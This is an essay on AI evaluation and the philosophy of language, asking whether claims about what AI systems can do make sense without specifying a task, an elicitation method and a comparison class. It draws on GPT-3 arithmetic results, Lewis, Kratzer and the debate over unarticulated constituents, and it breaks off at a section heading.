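# Whether AI capabilities can be stated without naming a task, an elicitation method and a comparison class

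## What a capability claim is and how one is tested

A capability claim is a sentence saying that an AI system can do something, or how well it can do it. Examples are "GPT-4 can pass the bar exam" and "this system is superhuman at persuasion". Most of these systems are language models, programs that take in text and produce a continuation of it, and much of the evidence comes from giving them problems and counting right answers. The question is whether a capability claim can be true or false without specifying a task, a way of drawing out the performance and a group to compare with.

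A simple capability claim is "this model can do two-digit addition". To check it, someone would have to know which sums to use, in what form the model receives them, how much help and how many attempts it gets, and how many sums it has to get right. The claim specifies none of this. It also doesn't specify a time, but that omission seems harmless. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, call such claims generic, in the way that "Jian can hit a home run" is generic and "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is not.

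### One evaluation from start to finish

The evaluator begins by choosing problems. If both numbers run from 10 to 99, there are 8,100 ordered sums, few enough to use them all. With three-digit numbers there are 810,000, so the evaluator has to draw a sample. Someone also has to decide whether sums like 7 + 45 belong and what counts as solving a sum. The problems and the rule for what counts as solving them make up the task. A benchmark is a reusable task, with a fixed set of problems and a way of turning the answers into a score. For example, the research group EleutherAI distributes a file of two-digit sums, one of ten small arithmetic tests that OpenAI first used on its model GPT-3.

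The field has no settled vocabulary. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks put to a model. It notes that others call this a benchmark and reserve "evaluation" for the whole activity. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices in the field as "only beginning to emerge".

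To test a language model on a pair of numbers, an evaluator has to turn them into a prompt, the text that the model receives. Harding and Sharadin give the example of the template "What is x + y?", with the numbers filled in. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, with a prompt containing two solved sums, 15 + 85 = 100 and 65 + 12 = 77, followed by the unfinished line "43 + 90 =". Evaluators call a prompt without solved examples zero-shot and a prompt with several of them few-shot.

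The choice can matter a great deal. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is of historical interest only, but its results, as *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) tabulates them, are unusually clean. These are the percentages of sums it got right:

| Digits in each number | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 80.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 9.3 |

Both columns show results for the same model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, suggests that the weaker results come partly from a failure to adapt to the task, or even to recognise it. If so, some of the 23-point gap in the top row has little to do with how well the model can add.

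Next the model runs inside a harness (often called a "scaffold"), the software that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. For addition, the harness might be a few lines of code. If it also includes a calculator, the test is of a model with a calculator, and people may disagree about whether that is the system they meant to ask about. The result also depends on the budget the evaluator sets, meaning how much text the model may produce, how many attempts it gets or how much money the run may cost. NAAIMES adds that a model's answers can vary from run to run even with the randomness setting at zero, and that two companies serving the same model may deliver it with materially different capabilities.

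Elicitation is everything the evaluator does to draw out performance: prompts, tools, harness, attempts, budget and any further training. NAAIMES says an evaluator who wants to know how a model will do for ordinary customers should elicit performance at those customers' level, rather than seek the highest obtainable score. At any level of elicitation, the network wants evaluators to try out prompts on one part of the problems and report results on another, and it counts failing to do so among the most common and consequential elicitation mistakes. If someone tries forty prompts on the same hundred problems and reports the best score, that score will partly reflect luck.

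The tester then scores the model's answers. A program can check whether the answer to 43 + 90 is 133, but it must also accept "one hundred and thirty-three" and "The answer is 133." Harding and Sharadin mention a case in which GPT-4 appeared to have got worse at a coding task between two versions because the scoring rule could not handle a superficial change in how it laid out its code.

If the model gets several attempts at each sum, the evaluator must also decide how to combine them. Suppose a model gets five independent attempts at each sum, each with a 70% chance of being right. Its average over attempts is 70%. Its score is about 84% if a sum counts when at least three attempts are right, 99.8% if one is enough, and 17% if all five must be right. Whether "can do two-digit addition" sounds fair or absurd therefore depends on how the evaluator summarizes the same answers.

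Last, the evaluator averages the results over the problems and compares the score with a standard. If the model got 190 of 200 sampled sums right, it scored 95%, with a sampling error of about three points either way. To judge whether that score is good, NAAIMES recommends a baseline, which is the score of people or other systems on the same problems. The conditions for a human baseline must also be specified, since adults with a pencil and no time limit will beat adults doing timed mental arithmetic. The comparison class is the group that sets the standard, such as schoolchildren, accountants or last year's models.

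### Performance and capability

A test of 200 sums gives the evaluator a record of performance, which is the set of answers the system gave to those prompts on that day. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluation is for prediction, and that calling a system fit for a purpose means expecting it to do acceptably on problems it hasn't met yet. A capability is what someone infers from the performance to make such a prediction, and the inference can credit the system with an ability it lacks or miss one it has.

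A failure doesn't necessarily show that the capability is missing. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but does badly in a dark room. The GPT-3 figures look like a similar case, since anyone who saw only the zero-shot column would have rated the model lower than the other column warrants. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the cause may be an ambiguous question or an error in extracting the answer.

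A correct answer also isn't always evidence of a capability. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it doesn't show that the model can add, because the prompt supplied the answer.

Researchers disagree about how closely capability is tied to performance. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) ties the two closely, defining a capability as present when average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above some baseline, even with small changes of wording. Burden instead treats capabilities as hidden factors in the system that explain its scores, so a report of one shouldn't change when the evaluator mixes in easier problems. In his example, a maze-solver's success rate depends on which mazes are in the test, but the size of the largest maze it can reliably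 solve does not.

The same approach works for GPT-3's addition results. In the few-shot setting, GPT-3 would have scored about 55% on a test split evenly between two-digit and five-digit sums, and 100% on a test of two-digit sums alone. The description "reliable up to two digits" fits it equally well whichever test is used. This is a clear improvement on a bare percentage, but it still mentions a kind of problem and is based on few-shot results.

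### From a narrow test to a broad claim

Most public capability claims are broader than the tests behind them. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's HAI institute, describes the usual pattern, in which a company tests its model on something narrow, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claims something broad, such as "reasoning". The guide recommends asking exactly what the claim is, what the company tested, and whether the two match.

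The research paper behind the guide, *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), breaks the step into stages. In its example, the measurement is that a system correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone interprets this as proficiency in competition-level algebra, and then the same person or someone else claims that the system has human-level mathematical reasoning. That claim needs far more support than the 15 answers give it, because human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems reveal little about. The same answers might still be decent evidence that the system can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook.

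The two works distinguish a criterion, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which an evaluator can measure directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which is abstract and needs stand-ins. Stanford HAI gives "model A can be used as a calculator" as an example of a modest claim that arithmetic accuracy might support. Whether it does depends on which arithmetic is tested. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only about one in eleven five-digit sums right. So even a claim about a criterion can go well beyond what anyone measured.

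The harm from misreading a capability claim depends on who misreads it. A developer who mistakes a benchmark score for the capability it was meant to track may train the model further in a way that amounts to what Salaudeen and colleagues call "teaching to the test", which raises the score without improving the model. An evaluator who elicits too little may report that a model lacks an ability that its users soon find. An evaluator may also pass a system that isn't ready, which Burden thinks could put unsuitable systems into safety-critical work. When journalists misread a claim, the harm falls mostly on their readers, some of them investors, who read the broad claim without being told about the narrow test behind it.

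Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and providers of those models have heavier obligations. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks miss what makes a model risky, the classification may mean little and create a false sense of security. Carro, Mester and colleagues add in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) that governments without well-designed evaluations may end up relying on selectively reported results.

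### What "without naming" can mean

It may well be good advice to state the task, elicitation method and comparison class with every capability claim. Whether a claim *can* be true or false without naming them is a separate question, and an ambiguous one, because a speaker can leave something unnamed in at least three ways. The item may be unspoken but understood, as the place usually is in "it's raining". It may be covered by "some" or "every", so that no particular item is needed. Or the claim may not depend on it, as the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable values set during training) doesn't depend on the prompt.

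An invented model, K, shows that these can differ. K gets 98% of two-digit sums right when the prompt includes two solved sums, and 60% when the question stands alone. No prompt raises its accuracy above 98%. Everyone agrees that 95% accuracy is enough. Researchers have looked inside K and found a stored table of sums but no mechanism that adds. K often fails to reach the table when the question stands alone. Someone then says, "K can do two-digit addition."

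- If the prompt is unspoken but understood, the truth of the sentence depends on who is talking. It is true in a laboratory where everybody puts solved sums in the prompt, and false in an office whose staff type the bare question.
- If the sentence means "under some prompt", it is true in both places. If it means "under every prompt", it is false in both.
- If the sentence is about K alone, and says that K contains a procedure for adding, it is false in both places and no prompt could make it true. Had the researchers found such a procedure, but one that no prompt could bring into play, this version would be true and "under some prompt" false.

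"Can add" need not mean "contains a procedure for adding". Harding and Sharadin allow that someone who had memorised every Ming vase could fairly count as able to spot forgeries. But a capability claim that doesn't depend on the prompt would have to rest on some fact that stays the same when the prompt changes. A claim that a model can add given "some prompt" also needs limits on which prompts count, since a prompt that listed all 8,100 answers would let a model pass by copying.

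The same three possibilities arise for the other two items. "K is good at addition" may leave "for a model of its size" understood, or it may mean that K is better than some people or better than every person. It may also just mean that K's answers are nearly always right, which could be true even if there were nobody to compare K with. With three possibilities for each of the three items, there are nine questions to consider. A counterexample to the thesis that a capability claim always needs all three items has to be a claim whose truth is independent of at least one of them. A claim that merely doesn't mention an item is not enough, since the item may be understood or covered by "some" or "every".

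## How a claim can have places it does not mention

"Ann is a parent" is a complete sentence, although a parent is always a parent of somebody. Removing "Ann" leaves the predicate "is a parent", which has one place, a slot that a name has to fill before there is anything true or false. The predicate "is a parent of" has two places, one for the parent and one for the child. "Ann is a parent" is true if Ann is a parent of someone, so it does depend on a child, but "someone" fills the place where the child's name would go.

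"Is tall" also seems to have one place, but speakers who call someone tall usually have a particular group in mind. A man of 170 cm may be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. If any group counted, nearly everybody would be tall.

"Is simultaneous with" appears to have two places, one for each event, and for centuries nobody suspected a third. According to special relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same time also depends on a frame of reference, meaning the state of motion from which someone times them. Suppose lightning strikes two points 300 km apart at the same moment by clocks on the ground. By clocks on a craft flying along the line between them at a tenth of the speed of light, the strikes come about a tenth of a millisecond apart. Neither "simultaneous in every frame" nor "simultaneous in some frame" matches what people had meant by the word, because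 the first is true only of events that share a location as well as a time, while the second is true of any two events too far apart for light to get from one to the other.

"K can do two-digit addition" could resemble any of these.

### The relation behind the claim

Let S(m, t, e) be the rate at which system m succeeds at task t under elicitation e. For GPT-3 and two-digit addition, S was 76.9% when the prompt contained no solved sums and 100% when it contained several. Most capability claims then have the form

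S(m, t, e) ≥ r

where r is the success rate that the speaker requires. With r at 95%, the claim that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers is true for the prompt with solved sums and false for the prompt without them. S is the rate over all the problems and attempts that the task and elicitation allow, so a score on a sample only estimates it.

The formula has no slot for a comparison class. A class enters only when someone uses it to set r. "K gets at least 95% of two-digit sums right" sets r by giving a number. "K is at least as good at two-digit sums as a typical accountant" sets r at whatever a typical accountant scores:

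S(K, t, e) ≥ S(typical accountant, t, e′)

Here e′ stands for the conditions under which the accountants worked, such as how long they had and whether they could use a pencil. A claim with a comparison class therefore leaves more to specify than a claim with a number.

The reason for choosing a threshold isn't part of the claim made with it, even if a comparison class lies behind every threshold. Whoever chose 95% probably did so because competent clerks reach it, but if every clerk got worse at sums tomorrow, it would be easier for K to match the clerks and no easier for it to reach 95%. Similarly, a town may set a speed limit of 30 miles an hour after studying ordinary drivers, but whether a car has broken the limit depends only on how fast it was going.

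So the three items seem to play different roles. The task and the elicitation method affect the rate itself, while the comparison class affects only r, the level the rate has to reach. When a claim uses a word like "good" or "superhuman" instead of a number, a comparison class may be the only thing that can supply r.

### Fixing a place and binding it

A relation with several places becomes a predicate with one place if all the other places are filled. One way to fill a place is to fix it, which means naming a specific value. "Gets at least 95% of two-digit sums right when the prompt contains two solved sums" fixes the task and the elicitation method, so it is true or false of a system with nothing more to specify. The other way is to bind the place with "some" or "every", as in "gets at least 95% of two-digit sums right under some elicitation". This is also true or false of a system by itself.

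One-place capability predicates are therefore easy to construct. "Is taller than the Eiffel Tower" has one place, even though being taller is a relation between two things. Given ten tasks, ten elicitation methods and a single threshold, a developer can construct a hundred such predicates by fixing one of each, and can pick the flattering ones. A sentence that names no elicitation method is therefore not enough to show that a capability doesn't depend on elicitation.

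Binding a place with "some" or "every" also requires a range of things that could fill it. For "parent", the range can be left open, because having any child makes someone a parent. But if the range includes every possible prompt, the claim that a model answers correctly with some prompt is too easy to satisfy, since one prompt lists all the answers. The claim that it answers correctly with every prompt is too hard to satisfy, since another prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question.

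Generic claims such as "Jian can hit a home run" probably mean something looser, like "under most ordinary conditions". "Most" requires a range of conditions and a way of counting them. The number of possible prompts is unlimited, and weighting them by how often customers type them may give a different majority from weighting every wording equally. Binding saves the speaker from naming an elicitation, but someone still has to decide which elicitations count.

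### What follows from what

The invented model K scores 98% with solved sums in the prompt and 60% without them. Let the threshold r be 95%. The 98% score entails that K reaches r under some elicitation, but not that it does so under every elicitation or any other particular one. The 60% score shows that K does not reach r under every elicitation. Reaching 95% also entails reaching any lower threshold.

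"Cannot" is the denial of "can", so what it means depends on what "can" meant. If "K can add" means that K reaches the threshold under some elicitation, "K cannot add" means that K reaches it under none:

for every e, S(K, t, e) < r

If "can" means "under some elicitation", one good result is enough to establish it, but no list of bad results quite establishes "cannot", because someone may yet try another prompt. If "can" means "under every elicitation", a single bad result is enough for "cannot", but no list of good results quite establishes "can". An evaluator who fixes the elicitation can settle the matter either way with one large test, but "cannot" then means only "does not, when set up like this". Readers may well take "the model cannot do it" to mean that no setup would help. On David Lewis's and Angelika Kratzer's accounts of "can", context limits which possibilities count, so the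 evaluator and the reader may both be using the word correctly.

The threshold causes a similar but smaller problem. By the 95% standard, GPT-3 "could not" add two-digit numbers when given only the question, although it answered more than three in four correctly.

Rankings are also less robust than they look. Suppose three models get these percentages on one task under three setups, a setup being one particular elicitation:

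| | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Setup 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model P | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model Q | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Model R | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Within any column, "better than" is transitive, so if P beats Q and Q beats R, then P beats R. This doesn't hold across columns, where P beats Q under setup 1, Q beats R under setup 2, and R beats P under setup 3. Adding "under most setups" to the claim doesn't help. P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each under two of the three setups, so the ranking is still circular. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern in elections in the eighteenth century.

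Ranking the models by their averages, or by each model's best setup, can't produce a circle, because each model gets a single number. In this table, both methods produce a three-way tie. Ranking one model above another only if it is better under every setup can't produce a circle either, but here it leaves all three unranked. If one report finds that P beat Q and another finds that Q beat R, a reader can't conclude anything about P and R without knowing that both reports used the same task and setup.

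### One setup for every task

Suppose we test one system on two tasks in two setups. Task 1 is to multiply ten-digit numbers and task 2 is to write out a long proof. Setup A includes a calculator but cuts every answer off after fifty words. Setup B has no word limit and no calculator.

| | Setup A | Setup B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task 1 | solves | fails |
| Task 2 | fails | solves |

"For each task there is a setup under which the system solves it" is true, but "There is a setup under which the system solves every task" is false. The two claims differ only in whether the task or the setup comes first. The second entails the first, but inferring the second from the first is a fallacy. Everyone has a birthday, for example, but no day is everyone's birthday.

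"It can do both" could mean that the system can do each task under some setup, or that it can do both under the same setup. A company that reports each benchmark under whichever setup suited it best has evidence only for the first, weaker claim. A customer who will install the system once and use it for whatever comes in needs the stronger one.

The obvious remedy is a setup C that has a calculator and no word limit. If C is within the range, the stronger claim may be true, although the table doesn't show it. Someone would have to build and test C, because a model can do worse when it has more tools to choose between. Another remedy is a harness that classifies each problem and switches between A and B accordingly. If it picks the right setup 90% of the time on each task, and the system always succeeds under the right setup and never under the wrong one, S is 90% on both tasks. That is enough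 if r is 90%, but not if r is 95%.

### Is the place in the sentence?

So far we have treated "K can add" as a claim with a place for an elicitation method, although the words don't mention one. Philosophers of language have argued for forty years about a similar question, which is how to understand sentences like "It is raining" that don't name a location. Most of that argument applies here.

The idea started with John Perry's "Thought without Representation" (1986). Vallée (2018) retells Perry's story in *Weather Predicates, Unarticulation and Utterances*. Perry's son looked out of a window in Palo Alto one Sunday morning and said, "It is raining." His remark was true because it was raining in Palo Alto, but none of his words stood for Palo Alto. Perry called the town an unarticulated constituent of the remark. The town is part of the conditions under which the remark is true. Beñat Esnaola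 thinks some philosophers have misread Perry on this point.

Perry also imagined the Z-landers, who never travel or hear from anywhere else. They say "it is raining" without any idea of a location, because for them there is only one place where it could be raining. Similarly, the staff of a laboratory that has only ever used one harness could talk for years about what their model can do without suspecting that the harness matters.

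One test for an unspoken place is whether one person can affirm a sentence and another can deny it without the two disagreeing. If a man in Palo Alto says "it's raining" and a woman in New York says "it isn't raining", both can be right. Now suppose someone in the laboratory that always includes solved sums says "K can add", and someone in the office that never includes them says "K can't add".

This case is less clear than the weather case. When the woman in New York learns about the rain in Palo Alto, she takes nothing back. The office worker who learns about the solved sums may well say, "Oh, so it can add. We were asking it wrong." This retraction suggests that by "can" she means "can under some reasonable prompt", with the place bound rather than left to context. But she might equally say, "Well, it can't the way we use it." Both replies are ordinary English, so speakers may have no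 settled reading of "can".

*Semantics in Context* uses a sharper version of the test, which Stanley takes from the linguist Luisa Martí. Someone in New York says on the phone, "It's raining." Delia, who is in Ithaca and can see a clear New York sky on television, answers, "No it isn't. But it's raining here." Her reply makes sense, so New York was part of what the speaker claimed. In another case, somebody points at a dirty plate and says "John ate", meaning that John ate the mushrooms. "No he didn't; he ate broccoli instead" is a bad reply even if John never touched the mushrooms, because the speaker hadn't claimed that he ate them, though hearers would have assumed it. The elicitation method seems to be part of a capability claim, much as New York was part of the claim about rain. If one engineer says "K can solve it" and another answers "No it can't, though it can with the other harness",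 the reply makes sense.

The best-known test is the binding argument from Stanley's *Context and Logical Form* (2000). His example is "Every time John lights a cigarette, it rains", which people naturally take to mean that it rains where John is. Ostertag, reviewing Stanley's book *Language in Context*, points out that the sentence is false if John smokes in Manhattan and it immediately begins to rain in Boston instead. The location of the rain varies with the lightings. Stanley infers that "rains" comes with an unpronounced variable for location, which "every time" can bind.

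The counterpart for AI is "Whichever harness we used, it could solve it", which means that S(m, t, h) is at least r for every harness h that the speakers used. If "could solve it" had no slot for a harness, it would be hard to see what "whichever harness we used" applied to. The same argument applies to the comparison class. "Every price range has a model that is good at addition" most naturally means that each range has a model that is good at addition for its price, so the standard changes from one range to the next.

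### The objection from too many places

Cappelen and Lepore (2002), in *Indexicality, Binding, Anaphora and A Priori Truth*, think that the binding argument proves far too much. They imagine Sally, a confused anthropologist who wants to know whether mathematical truths are universal. She reports, "Everywhere I go, 2+2=4." By the same reasoning, "2+2=4" would have a hidden slot for a location, and if Sally adds that it holds no matter when she goes, another for a time.

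They compare this with an older problem about verbs, which they credit to the philosopher Donald Davidson. "Mary kissed John in the park after midnight behind his left ear" entails "Mary kissed John". If we explain this by giving "kissed" hidden slots for a location, a time and a part of the body, the word will need an unlimited number of slots, and it becomes a mystery how anyone learns it.

Cappelen and Lepore weren't writing about AI, but their objection applies to it. "Whichever random seed we used, it could solve it" is as good a sentence as the one about harnesses, and so is "whichever chip we ran it on". (The seed is the number that starts off the random choices a model makes as it writes.) Success does depend on both. Chips, for example, differ in how they round numbers, and a tiny difference can change one word of the model's answer, which may change the rest. If each of these has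 a place, a full capability claim needs a seed, a chip, a numerical precision and perhaps the load on the server that day. The thesis that it needs exactly three items would then be wrong because three is too few.

Stanley replies that Sally's sentence about arithmetic doesn't have the reading in question. It is unclear what it would mean for a sum to be true at a location, and Sally's confusion can't give her words a meaning they lack. That seems right about arithmetic, but the same reply doesn't work for seeds, since everyone understands what it means for a model to solve a problem with one seed and fail with another.

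He also says that Cappelen and Lepore attack a version of the argument he never put forward, in which the longer sentence would be ungrammatical without a hidden slot. The most modest version he recognises is an inference to the best explanation: there is probably a slot, because nothing else explains why the location varies. The strength of that version depends on the lack of a rival explanation.

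The denial test allows fewer places than the binding argument does. Ostertag points out that the binding argument alone would find a slot for a location in "dances", because "Every time I am at a disco, Nina is dancing" puts her at that disco. But nobody can use "Nina is dancing" to say, rather than hint, that she is dancing in Manhattan. A defender of hidden slots can require each one to pass both tests. Seeds seem to fail the denial test, because "No it can't, though it could with seed 41" sounds like a joke or an admission that it can.

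Hardware is harder to classify. "No it can't, though it could on a bigger chip" is a good reply if the model ran out of memory, but a silly one if the chips differ only in their rounding. The grammar is the same in both cases, so the judgement seems to depend on what people care about.

This is close to what Cappelen and Lepore propose in *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* (2005). They hold that "it's raining" means only that it is raining at the time, with no location involved. Hearers look for a location because they care who gets wet and whose carrots grow, which depends on where the rain falls. These facts have nothing to do with the verb. By the same reasoning, "K can add" would be complete as it stands. People ask about the prompt because they will have to write one, and don't ask about the seed because hardly anyone chooses it.

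Speakers sometimes mean no particular location. *It Is Raining (Somewhere)* (Recanati 2007) defends an example that *Unarticulated Constituents Revisited* (Martí 2006) sets out in full. Rain has become very rare, and detectors all over a territory are wired to a single bell, with a board of lights to show which detector has gone off. After weeks of drought the bell rings, and a weatherman in the next room, who can't see the board, shouts "It's raining!" He means that it is raining somewhere in the territory. Similarly, an engineer whose program is trying thousands of harnesses on an unsolved problem might hear an alert and shout "It can solve it!" before finding out which harness had worked. She would mean that it can solve the problem under some elicitation.

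In ordinary speech, "some" can bind the place for an elicitation method but apparently not the place for a comparison class, which is another way the items differ. Stanley imagines pointing at a tiny man among men of normal size and saying "That man is tall". The man is tall for some class, such as mice, but no competent speaker can hear the sentence as true for that reason. Presumably, nobody can hear "K is good at addition" as true because K adds better than some class of programs that add very badly.

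### Attempts in place of extra slots

Davidson's own solution for verbs was to bring in events. On his analysis, "Mary kissed John" means that there was an event and it was a kissing of John by Mary. "In the park" adds that the event took place in the park. A speaker can add any number of descriptions of the event without the verb needing another slot. Cappelen and Lepore sketch, but do not endorse, a similar treatment of Stanley's sentences that avoids hidden variables.

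For capability claims, the natural event is an attempt. Every attempt has a prompt, a harness, a seed and a chip, just as every kiss has a location and a time, and a speaker can mention as many of these as she needs. S(m, t, e) is then the share of m's attempts at t under e that succeed. The formula needs no place for the seed because it averages over attempts, and averaging is another way to bind a place.

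Averaging over all the prompts that customers type would likewise remove the slot for elicitation. If prompts should have their own slot and seeds shouldn't, the reason is practical. A prompt that works on one sum will usually work on the next, so people can find a good one and keep it, whereas a lucky seed helps with only one problem. It is also nearly uninformative to say that a model can solve a problem with some seed. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 99.5% chance of solving it with at least one of fifty seeds.

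Stanley himself later came to prefer an analysis that brings in events, but Ostertag argues that it threatens the distinction Stanley wanted between "rains" and "eats". An eating involves some food just as a raining involves some location, so it is hard to explain why the location can be part of the claim and the food can't. Likewise, if the prompt and the seed are both features of an attempt, the analysis doesn't explain why one of them seems to be part of "K can solve it" and the other doesn't.

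### What the formula leaves open

Everyone in this dispute can accept that every attempt K makes at a sum happens under some elicitation. They disagree about what the sentence "K can add" itself means. In *Liberating Content*, Cappelen and Lepore reject the assumption that a theory of what sentences mean has to fit people's intuitions about what speakers said. Many arguments for hidden places rely on that assumption. Cappelen and Lepore do use one family of tests, which check whether speakers in different contexts can share the same content, and they defend these tests in *Reply to Hawthorne*. A journalist who writes "the lab says that K can add" repeats the lab's words, and her readers think they know what the lab claimed. If those words tacitly referred to the lab's prompts, either her report is wrong or her readers have understood less than they think.

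Bach holds instead, in *Minimalism for dummies*, that some sentences are incomplete and so express nothing true or false, even in a context. If "K can add" is one of these, it needs an elicitation before anyone can agree or disagree with it. So the sentence might refer to a particular elicitation, be complete without one, or not yet make a claim. The inferences about "some", "every" and "cannot" hold whenever a speaker means the relation S, but they can't show that she means it.

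Usage may not be the best guide in any case. Simultaneity has always depended on the frame of reference, but it took physics to discover this. No study of how English speakers use "simultaneous" would have revealed it.

A success rate depends on a task and an elicitation, but it would also be a mistake to infer that it can't be a property of K alone. A key opens some locks and not others, so "opens" is a relation, yet the key's shape is the same whichever lock it is in. Similarly, K has the same full table of success rates, with a row for every task and a column for every elicitation, whichever prompt someone types. S(K, t, e) can be read as a relation between K, a task and an elicitation, or as one entry in a table that belongs to K alone, and the number is the same on either reading.

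## Whether a capability belongs to the system alone

If K has its whole table of success rates whichever prompt someone types, being able to add may be a property of K, just as fragility is a property of a wine glass. People explain "fragile" by describing what would happen if something struck the glass, but a glass that nobody ever strikes is fragile too. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under given conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "ability", "capability" and "capacity" among the words for dispositions.

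The number of places a predicate has doesn't settle whether the property depends on anything outside its owner. "Is a widow" has one place, but a woman can become a widow through a death a thousand miles away. "Is soluble in water" mentions a second substance, but a sugar lump is soluble because of its own make-up, even when there is no water around. "Can add when the prompt contains solved sums" could be like "is soluble in water", with the prompt mentioned only to specify which property of K the speaker means.

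A property of a thing is intrinsic if every exact duplicate of the thing must share it, whatever the duplicate's surroundings, and extrinsic otherwise. This test suits AI systems unusually well because anyone with K's parameters can make a duplicate. If K's ability to add is intrinsic, a copy in another country must add equally well when someone runs it in the same way with the same prompts, which seems right for addition.

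### Keys and mail servers

In 2003 Jennifer McKitrick argued that some dispositions are extrinsic. A key that can open a certain front door loses that power when the owner changes the lock, even though the key itself hasn't changed. A town stops being vulnerable when someone builds a fortress around it. These powers otherwise look like dispositions, since before the lock was changed, the door would have opened if someone had turned the key in it.

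Some capability claims, like the claim about the key, can become false without any change in the system. "K can break into the company's mail server" may stop being true because an engineer repairs a flaw in the server. "K can persuade undecided voters" could stop being true if voters grew warier of machines. Adding 23 and 34 is different, because nobody can change the sum.

Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, rejects McKitrick's definition and notes that Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis all held that dispositions are intrinsic. His reasons include simplicity and the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions in a world that contained nothing else. A defender of this view can say that the key still has the power to open any lock of a certain shape, and that the owner has merely removed the only such lock from the house. By the same reasoning, K can still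 exploit a certain kind of flaw, but the mail server no longer has that flaw.

This redescription probably works for most capability claims, but the task must be described more fully. "Can break into the company's mail server" becomes "can break into a server with a specific flaw", which remains true of K and all its copies whatever the company does. But the company asked about its own server. The extrinsic claim answers that question directly, while the intrinsic claim answers it only if the company also knows whether its server still has the flaw.

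It may not matter much whether we credit a capability to the system alone. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis considers a disc that would cause him to have a sensation of yellow if he and it came together. We could say that the disc is disposed to influence him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the pair is disposed to produce the sensation. In simple cases these descriptions are equivalent. Likewise, we could credit a correct sum to K, to the prompt or to both. Lewis makes an exception for cases where bringing the two together would change their dispositions. An evaluation that includes further training is such a case, because the system that takes the final test is not quite the one the evaluator started with.

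### The facts held fixed

Lewis (1976) develops his account of "can" in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* through the case of Tim, who travels back to 1920 and lies in wait the next year to shoot his grandfather. Tim has a good rifle, plenty of practice and an easy target twenty yards away, so by any ordinary standard he can kill him. But his grandfather died in bed in 1957, so Tim can't kill him.

Lewis's solution is that something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts those are. Killing the grandfather is compatible with the facts about the rifle and the range, but not with those facts plus the fact that the grandfather lived until 1957. Similarly, Lewis can speak Finnish, and an ape can't, given the facts about his larynx and nervous system, but he can't if the facts also include that he never learned it. *Contextualism and Ability* states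 the principle formally: "S can φ" is true in a context if and only if S's φ-ing is compatible with the facts that the context holds fixed.

The compatibility should be more than logical. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, points out that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learnt it, and that even an ape's speaking Finnish is logically compatible with the facts about its larynx. The natural solution is to hold the laws of nature fixed too, including any that govern learning, though this makes the theory less simple than Lewis's statement of it.

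On this account, speakers who name an elicitation method or leave it open are choosing which facts to hold fixed. If they hold fixed K's parameters but nothing about the prompt, K can reach 95% on two-digit sums, because there is a prompt with which it does. If they also hold fixed the bare question that the office staff type, K can't. If they hold fixed only K's architecture, even an untrained network can add, in roughly the sense in which Lewis can speak Finnish, because it could be trained to. That sense of "can" is of little use to someone deciding whether to buy the network.

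Angelika Kratzer's 1977 analysis of "can" has the same form. As Santorio explains in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, the analysis counts "S can do A" as true if S does A in at least one of the possible situations compatible with the relevant facts. This condition is too easy to meet. In a case that Santorio adapts, a child who is bad at darts says, "I can hit the bull's-eye on this throw." She might hit it by luck, so the analysis counts her claim as true, but it doesn't seem true. Another player, Clem, always hits the board but has no control over where. She is able to hit the top or the bottom, but it would be wrong to say that she is able to hit the top. Similarly, a model that guesses on a true-or-false test can always give one of the two answers, but it would be wrong to say that it can give the right one.

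Harding and Sharadin invent an extreme case, a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any proof that has ever been written. If success in one lucky situation were enough to show a capability, UNIFORM would be able to do all of mathematics.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to exclude luck. Santorio keeps Kratzer's analysis but adds that some state of the subject must be causally sufficient for the result in suitable circumstances. A skilled player's intention to throw is sufficient for a hit, unlike the child's. The state needn't be an intention, since steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons without intending anything, so the analysis can apply to AI systems whether or not they are agents. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, instead requires success in a large enough proportion of the relevant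 possible situations. Her condition is close to the formula S(m, t, e) ≥ r, where r is the required proportion.

### From reliable success to trying

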